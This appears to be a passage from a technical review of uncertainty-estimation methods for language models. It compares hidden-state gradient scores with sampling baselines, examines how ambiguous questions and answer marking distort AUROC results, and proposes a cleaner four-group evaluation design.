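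A hidden state with only two entries shows the difficulty. One entry represents the wording of the question and the other represents the country.

| Model's answer depends on | Gradient (wording, country) | L1 norm | Change in log-probability when the wording entry moves by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country | (0, 3) | 3 | 0 |
| The wording | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.3 |

The two models' gradients have the same norm, even though only the first model passes the rephrasing test. A third model that gave "Lyon" and "Nice" a probability of 0.5 each regardless of the question would have a gradient of zero.

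Choosing hidden states by SPS may make this worse. A high SPS means that paraphrases have almost the same hidden state while different questions have quite different ones. The main directions of variation at that position are therefore changes in meaning, and the full gradient norm includes all of them. Rephrasing would have little effect on the answer there even if the gradient were large, because Δh is so small.

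SemGrad could still work for a different reason. A large gradient means that a slight change in the model's representation of the question would change its answer, which may be common when the model has learned little about the subject. This is plausible, but it needs to be tested, because the argument about rephrasing doesn't establish it. Rephrasing the question, measuring Δh and multiplying it by the gradient would follow that argument more closely, but each paraphrase would need another forward pass. With about the same amount of computation, ESI compares the full distributions without any approximation.

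The norm could also be small for other reasons. Later tokens can attend directly to the question's own tokens, so the model might make little use of the state at the chosen marker. A large hidden state can also make the norm small. Many current transformers rescale each state to a standard size before later tokens attend to it. In these models, doubling the state in the last layer of the band would leave the answer unchanged but halve that layer's gradient.

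Finally, a model can be stable and still be wrong. Papernotes states that the hidden-state gradient is close to zero only when the model's output matches the true distribution, but the model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia is a counterexample. As its probability for "Sydney" approaches one, the residual and the entropy weight both approach zero. SemGrad then fails to detect the confident error, just as the predicted-label score does.

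### Results on three question sets

The researchers tested LLaMA-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral-Nemo on SciQ, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and compared their scores with 11 existing methods. BEM, a model trained to judge whether an answer is equivalent to a reference answer, graded the replies. The researchers treated SciQ and TriviaQA as having one correct answer per question and TruthfulQA as having several. Kamat and colleagues note that TriviaQA accepts multiple phrasings of each answer, so the probability can still be spread across different wordings there.

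The strongest earlier method was SAR, the full version of Duan and colleagues' relevance weighting. It samples several answers and also gives more weight to those that agree with the others. The table shows the AUROCs that Papernotes reports, out of 100 and averaged over the three models.

| Question set | SAR | ExGrad | ParaGrad | SemGrad | HybridGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 74.86 | 74.33 | 75.02 | 74.50 | 75.35 |
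| TriviaQA | 84.13 | 83.37 | 84.81 | 82.50 | 83.90 |
| TruthfulQA | 66.99 | 64.06 | 66.95 | 70.25 | 70.53 |
| Average | 75.33 | 73.92 | 75.59 | 75.75 | 76.59 |

The text of the same summary gives SemGrad's lead over ExGrad on TruthfulQA as 6.82 points, but the table gives 6.19. The table is probably more reliable, because the averages in its last row agree with the rows above.

As the theory predicts, SemGrad did best against ParaGrad on TruthfulQA, where it led by 3.30 points. It trailed by 0.52 points on SciQ and 2.31 on TriviaQA, so its average advantage across the three sets is only 0.16 points. Because the two scores share the same entropy weights, this comparison is a better test of hidden-state gradients than the one with ExGrad.

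These results only partly support the abstract's claim that both methods outperform the state of the art. SemGrad scored below SAR on SciQ and TriviaQA. HybridGrad had the highest overall average and beat SAR on SciQ and TruthfulQA, but on TriviaQA it scored 0.23 points below SAR and 0.91 below ParaGrad. On SciQ and TruthfulQA, it also scored slightly higher than both of its components, which suggests that the components contain some different information.

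The TruthfulQA result is less certain than its two decimal places suggest. With 817 questions, about half answered correctly, a single AUROC near 70 has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The uncertainty in the difference between two scores is usually smaller because both rank the same answers, and averaging over three models reduces it a little further. A three-point lead is therefore credible but not overwhelming.

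It is also unclear whether having several valid answers is the cause. TruthfulQA differs from the other sets in its popular misconceptions as well as in its number of reference answers. Grünefeld and colleagues, who used parameter gradients, also got their best results on TruthfulQA and attributed them to conflict between misconceptions and true answers. SemGrad may be detecting the same conflict. If a misconception and the truth compete for probability, a small change in the representation of the question could shift probability from one to the other.

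### How much each part contributes

To see which choices mattered, the researchers altered SemGrad one part at a time. Papernotes gives these AUROCs for LLaMA-3.1 on TruthfulQA.

| Version of SemGrad | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full method | 69.42 |
| Euclidean norm instead of L1 | 69.42 |
| Last input token instead of the token chosen by SPS | 69.07 |
| No entropy weights | 68.98 |
| Only layer L − 1 | 68.13 |

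Each change lowered performance by less than 1.3 points, so none of these choices explains much of the lead over ParaGrad. The position chosen by SPS was only 0.35 points better than the last input token, which can be found without paraphrases. Positions with a low SPS did much worse, and SPS correlated positively with AUROC across hidden states. SPS therefore seems more useful for avoiding bad positions than for choosing among good ones.

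That correlation shows that the choice of hidden states matters, and it fits the idea that the gradient should concern the question's meaning. But states with a high SPS may also have more influence on the answer, so the correlation does not establish that SemGrad measures stability under rephrasing.

Removing the entropy weights had a much larger effect on TriviaQA, where it lowered the AUROC by 3.4 points. When a question has one correct answer, a spread of probability is itself a sign of uncertainty, so part of SemGrad's performance there probably comes from the entropy rather than the hidden-state gradient. Scoring the answers by their mean token entropy alone would show how large that part is.

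### Requirements and speed

SemGrad requires access to the model's weights and activations, as any backward pass does. It also requires a new SPS search for each model, though not for each set of questions. In two of the three models, the best position was one of the markers that the chat template places in a fixed pattern around the user's message, so anyone who changes the template should probably repeat the search.

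SemGrad and HybridGrad took about a tenth as long per question as the sampling methods. Because of limitations in the PyTorch software library, the current program computes hidden-state gradients for all the tokens, although the score needs only one position. This takes extra memory and time.

The tests covered short answers, each making roughly one claim. In a long reply, many uninformative tokens could dilute the signal despite the entropy weights. A reply with several claims would also get only one score, so a user could not tell which claim to doubt.

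## Testing whether a score separates ignorance from several valid answers

Researchers test most uncertainty scores for language models the same way. A model answers a set of questions, and a program marks each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a list of reference answers. The AUROC then measures how well the score ranks wrong answers above right ones, so it depends on the marking and the mix of questions as well as on the score.

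*MAQA* notes that most evaluations use questions with a single correct answer, which removes the uncertainty that several valid answers would cause. Some researchers state this assumption openly. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, acknowledges that some ambiguity may remain in its question sets but treats the effect as negligible.

### Marking the answers

The simplest way to mark an answer is to count the words it shares with the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Its score combines the fraction of the answer and the fraction of the reference that this sequence covers. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" gets 0.29, because only one of its six words matches. The wrong answer "It is not Paris" gets a higher score, 0.40, because it is shorter.

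Learned matchers such as BEM and AlignScore are trained to compare an answer with a reference, so they can recognise paraphrases, but they can also be strict. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, AlignScore rejected "2001" where the reference was "2001 fiscal year", while a language-model judge accepted it. On AmbigQA, Qwen3-14B answered 53% of questions correctly according to the judge but only 33% according to AlignScore. On TriviaQA, the figures were 72% and 71%.

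A language-model judge is most useful for handling differences in wording, but it doesn't necessarily make up for missing references. Grünefeld and colleagues instructed their judge to check whether an answer means the same as one of the references. If the list for "Name a city in France" contains only Paris, Lyon and Marseille, a judge that follows this instruction should reject the correct answer "Nice".

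Short reference lists can make a score look good at finding errors when it is only detecting questions with several valid answers. Suppose a model knows the answers to 100 questions with one valid answer and 100 questions with four, and splits its probability evenly among the four. All its answers are correct. The output residual is close to zero for the first 100 answers and large for the others. If each reference list contains only one of the four valid answers, the grading program wrongly rejects about 75 answers. All 75 have high scores, while 100 of the 125 accepted answers have low scores, so the AUROC is 0.90. A better score, unaffected by the number of valid answers, would get 0.5.

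A very generous list of accepted answers causes a different problem, because it can make a question almost impossible to get wrong. NCQA is a small set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages. When the evidence conflicts, both "yes" and "no" count as correct, so all five models in the ambiguity study were right on every such question. Anyone who knows which questions have conflicting evidence can therefore predict most of the errors without measuring the model's uncertainty.

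### How the mix of questions hides the fault

Even with perfect marking, a test set made up mostly of questions with one valid answer can hide a score's failure on questions with several. For example, a score might always rank ignorance above knowledge when a question has one valid answer, but give the same value to ignorance and to knowledge of several valid answers. This example assumes the model is wrong whenever it is ignorant.

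On single-answer questions alone, the AUROC is 1.0. If half of the known questions have several valid answers, a wrong answer beats a right one in half of the pairs and ties in the other half, which gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. In general, if a fraction f of the right answers belong to questions with several valid answers,

AUROC = 1 − f/2

If the score instead ranks those answers above the wrong ones, the AUROC is 1 − f.

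| Share of right answers from questions with several valid answers | AUROC if they tie with ignorance | AUROC if they rank above ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.10 |

An AUROC of 0.95 would look excellent, although the score fails completely on one question in ten that the model can answer.

The share of ambiguous questions in TriviaQA, which researchers usually treat as a single-answer set, is hard to determine. In the ambiguity study, a Qwen model labeled about 16% of the set as underspecified. The study's accuracy figures suggest a much higher share in the validation questions. Qwen3-14B answered 75.9% of the unambiguous questions correctly, 67.5% of the ambiguous ones and 71.9% overall, which is possible only if about 48% were ambiguous. The other four models' results imply nearly the same share. The imaginary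 score would have an AUROC of 0.93 if the share is 16% and 0.78 if it is 48%. The real effect is probably smaller, because not every underspecified question leads a model to spread its probability over several answers.

### Why two papers disagree about TriviaQA

Two papers from 2026 report very different results for parameter gradients on TriviaQA, but their tests differed in nearly every respect. The SemGrad paper's parameter-gradient score, ParaGrad, had an average AUROC of 0.85 according to Papernotes, while the epistemic score of Grünefeld and colleagues had 0.52.

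| | ParaGrad | Epistemic score |
|---|---|---|
| Models | LLaMA-3.1, Qwen3, Mistral-Nemo | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, OLMo 1B, Phi-4, all compressed |
| Quantity differentiated | Log-probability | Probability |
| Weights | Only the matrix that produces the logits | The model's parameters in general |
| Combining tokens | Sum weighted by entropy | Plain average |
| Marking | BEM | Language-model judge |
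| A sampling method in the same test | SAR, 0.84 | Semantic entropy, 0.55 |

Semantic entropy is the best clue, because it uses no gradients. In the tests by Grünefeld and colleagues, its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58 for all four models. Yet *Semantic Uncertainty* reported 0.83 on TriviaQA with a 30-billion-parameter model, and Kamat and colleagues got 0.74 to 0.81 with eleven models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. Something other than the gradient formula must have lowered the scores in Grünefeld and colleagues' tests, and small model size does not seem to be the reason.

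Random marking errors cannot explain it either. Suppose that a fraction a of the answers marked wrong are really right, that a fraction b of those marked right are really wrong, and that these errors are unrelated to the scores. Then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(true AUROC − 0.5)

Errors in the marks could lower a true AUROC of 0.80 to 0.55 only if the factor 1 − a − b were about 0.17. Even a perfect score would then have an AUROC of only 0.58. But P(True), in which the model judges its own answer, reached 0.69 with the same marks, so they must be more reliable than that.

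The remaining explanations include systematic marking errors, the prompts, the form of the answers, the sampling settings and model compression. For instance, longer answers could make it harder to group samples by meaning while barely affecting the model's judgement of its own reply. No direct evidence supports any of these explanations.

The gradient formula probably accounts for part of the gap as well. With the same answers and marks, the aleatoric term, which needs no gradient, scored 0.60, so the epistemic score did worse than the probabilities alone. A plausible cause is that the epistemic score differentiates the probability instead of its logarithm. For activations of the same size, a token that the model chose with probability 0.9 over a single alternative has a last-layer epistemic score of 0.016, and a token that it guessed from ten equally likely candidates has a score of 0.009,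 in units of ‖h‖². ParaGrad gives 0.065 and 4.14, in units of ‖h‖₁. The epistemic score therefore ranks the guess as more certain, while ParaGrad ranks it as much less certain.

The choice of layers could matter too. In the image experiments by Igoe and colleagues, gradients of the whole network performed worse than those of the last layer. Standard software does not compute gradients for weights compressed to 4 bits, so the epistemic score may have used only the uncompressed parts of each model.

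Token weighting seems less important. Removing the entropy weights from SemGrad lowered its performance on TriviaQA by 3.4 points, a tenth of the difference between the two papers' results. ExGrad, another parameter-gradient score, reached 0.83 in the same tests as ParaGrad.

Differences in set-up probably explain more of the gap than differences between the scores, because the set-up would also have to explain semantic entropy's low result. Computing ParaGrad on the answers and marks of Grünefeld and colleagues would settle this. A result near 0.6 would suggest that the set-up explains the gap, and a result near 0.8 would suggest that the formula does.

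### Why TruthfulQA does not isolate the problem

The SemGrad tests used TruthfulQA to represent questions with several valid answers, but Lin and colleagues built that benchmark around popular misconceptions. Grünefeld and colleagues cite the question of what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. A common false answer is that they grow in your stomach. The accepted answers range from "nothing happens" to the explanation that the seeds pass through the digestive system. A model can be uncertain because it has learned both the myth and the truth, or because it could phrase the truth in several ways and at several levels of detail.

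The model may also have learned the myth so well that it shows no uncertainty. TruthfulQA therefore combines at least three situations, and a higher AUROC does not show which one a new score handles better.

Suppose a model answers an artificial mix of 300 questions. On 100 of them, it splits its probability evenly between a myth and the truth, so half of its answers are wrong. On another 100, it splits its probability evenly between two true answers and is always right. On the last 100, it gives a myth a probability of 0.95 and always repeats it. The squared residual is 0.5 in the first two groups and 0.005 in the third, so its AUROC for detecting wrong answers is 0.17.

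Lowering the score for pairs of true answers to 0.005 would raise the AUROC to 0.50. Raising the score for the confident myths to 0.75 would instead raise it to 0.83, but would not correct how the score treats several valid answers. SemGrad's 3.3-point lead over ParaGrad on TruthfulQA could come from either kind of improvement, or from better detection of questions where the model splits its probability between a myth and the truth.

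The abstract of *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* claims a particular advantage in settings with multiple valid responses. To support that claim, an experiment would have to vary the number of valid answers while keeping the question's subject fixed and excluding misconceptions.

### Tests with known answer distributions

Tomov and colleagues compared each model's distribution over answers with an estimate of the true distribution, rather than marking answers right or wrong. They built two question sets, MAQA* with 468 questions and AmbigQA* with 2,553. They estimated the true distributions from co-occurrence counts in English Wikipedia, using an entailment model to check that the passages stated the relevant fact. Counts from other large text collections gave similar distributions.

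For each method, they computed concordance, the chance that the method correctly ranks two questions by epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty here is the KL divergence from the estimated distribution to the model's. As with AUROC, a concordance of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table averages their results over the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B.

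| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| SAR | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Small neural network trained on activations | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Disagreement among models was the best method on TriviaQA but no better than guessing on MAQA*. Performance fell steadily as the true distribution became more spread out. On the most ambiguous questions, many methods ranked the models' uncertainty in the wrong order. This makes sense because a model that is confident in one answer cannot match a true distribution that is spread over many.

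Tomov and colleagues trained the small network to predict epistemic uncertainty from the activations at the last token of the question. The network did slightly better than the output-based methods on MAQA*. This result is relevant to hidden-state gradients because SemGrad also uses hidden states that represent the question, though it measures how the answer changes with them instead of predicting uncertainty from them directly.

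These results depend on Wikipedia frequencies being a sensible target. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown language models would approach this distribution given unlimited data.

### Predicting ambiguity separately

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (June 2026) reports that error rates rose clearly with semantic entropy on unambiguous questions but hardly changed with it on ambiguous ones. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to predict ambiguity and used its output to adjust their error predictions.

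The test covered six uncertainty measures on five models. The ambiguity classifier is a small network that takes uncertainty measures as input and learns from questions labelled as ambiguous or unambiguous. Its AUROC was 0.69 to 0.73 on AmbigQA, where people labelled the questions, and about 0.62 on TriviaQA.

Two versions use the predicted probability that a question is ambiguous. The "gated" version trains one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for unambiguous ones, and mixes their outputs according to that probability. The "selective" version has a single error predictor and adjusts its output in proportion to that probability. Both also have an "oracle" form that uses the true labels.

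For example, the question of how many levels Pac-Man has can be read in different ways, making both 256 and 21 acceptable answers. An error predictor based on semantic entropy alone gave the model's answer a 73.8% chance of being wrong. The selective version reduced this to almost zero, although the classifier put the probability of ambiguity at only 0.53.

The next table gives the prediction rejection ratio (0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one) for Qwen3-14B with the gated version.

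| Question set and input to the error predictor | No ambiguity information | True labels | Predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| AmbigQA, all six measures | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| TriviaQA, mutual information | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |
| TriviaQA, all six measures | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |

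Predicted ambiguity often helped more than the true labels. The researchers suggest that a continuous probability contains more useful information than a yes-or-no label. For mutual information, a measure based on repeated prompting, true labels made almost no difference, while predicted ambiguity nearly tripled the ratio. Another explanation is that the classifier had learned from uncertainty measures, so its output probably also contained information about errors that mutual information lacked.

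When the error predictor already had all six measures, predicted ambiguity added only 0.016 on AmbigQA and 0.008 on TriviaQA. The selective version added 0.026 on TriviaQA. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the settings on the same validation questions they used for the results. Knowing whether a question is ambiguous therefore seems to help a little, but much of the larger improvement for single measures may come from something else.

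Neither this study nor the one by Tomov and colleagues tested a gradient score. Their results show that several kinds of uncertainty measure have trouble with ambiguity, but not whether gradient scores do better.

### A test with four groups

A more informative test would vary whether the model knows the answer independently of whether the question has one valid answer or several. The 539 matched sets of questions from *Why Don't You Know?* would supply much of the material. In that paper, models were about equally accurate on the single-answer and several-answer questions, but their correct answers got higher uncertainty scores when several answers were valid. Four of the five models have downloadable weights, so anyone could compute gradient scores for the same questions.

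The test could work as follows:

1. Use the single-answer and several-answer questions, and leave out those that need clarification, such as "Who is the president of this country?", an example from *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023).
2. Draw 20 answers to each question at temperature 1 and mark them against a complete list of valid answers. A person should check rejected answers, in case the list is missing some.
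3. Count a question as known if at least 18 of the 20 answers are valid, and as unknown if no more than five are. Known questions with several valid answers should also produce at least two of them regularly, because a model that always says "Lyon" does not test the problem.
4. Put unknown questions in a separate fifth group if the model nearly always gives the same wrong answer. This keeps learned falsehoods apart from guesses.
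5. Ask for the answer alone, without a full sentence, and compare only answers with the same number of tokens, since length affects most gradient scores.
6. Compute the uncertainty score for one greedy answer to each question, and calculate a separate AUROC for each pair of groups.

The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, so it would be sensible to repeat the analysis with others. Questions with many valid answers are also poorly suited to the unknown group, because guesses are often right by luck.

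In the table, AUROC is the chance that a question from the first group has a higher score than one from the second.

| Groups compared | Result for a good score | Result that shows a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown with one answer, known with one answer | Near 1 | Near 0.5: the score misses ignorance even in the simplest case |
| Known with several answers, known with one answer | Near 0.5 | Well above 0.5: the score penalises having several valid answers |
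| Unknown with one answer, known with several answers | Near 1 | Near 0.5: guessing and knowing several answers look alike. Below 0.5: knowing several answers looks worse |
| Unknown with several answers, known with several answers | Near 1 | Near 0.5: the score misses ignorance when several answers are valid |
| Consistently wrong, known with one answer | Near 1 | Near or below 0.5: the score misses confident errors |

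With 100 questions in each group, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so results between 0.42 and 0.58 would be hard to distinguish from chance. Detecting effects that small would require more questions.

A final comparison would show whether the gradient adds information beyond the output probabilities. It would pair each known question that has several valid answers with an unknown question that has only one, matched so that the model's probabilities are almost the same at the token where it chooses its answer. A score computed from those probabilities alone would have an AUROC of about 0.5 on these pairs. If a gradient score did clearly better, the extra information would have to come from the activations or from how the network responds to small changes.
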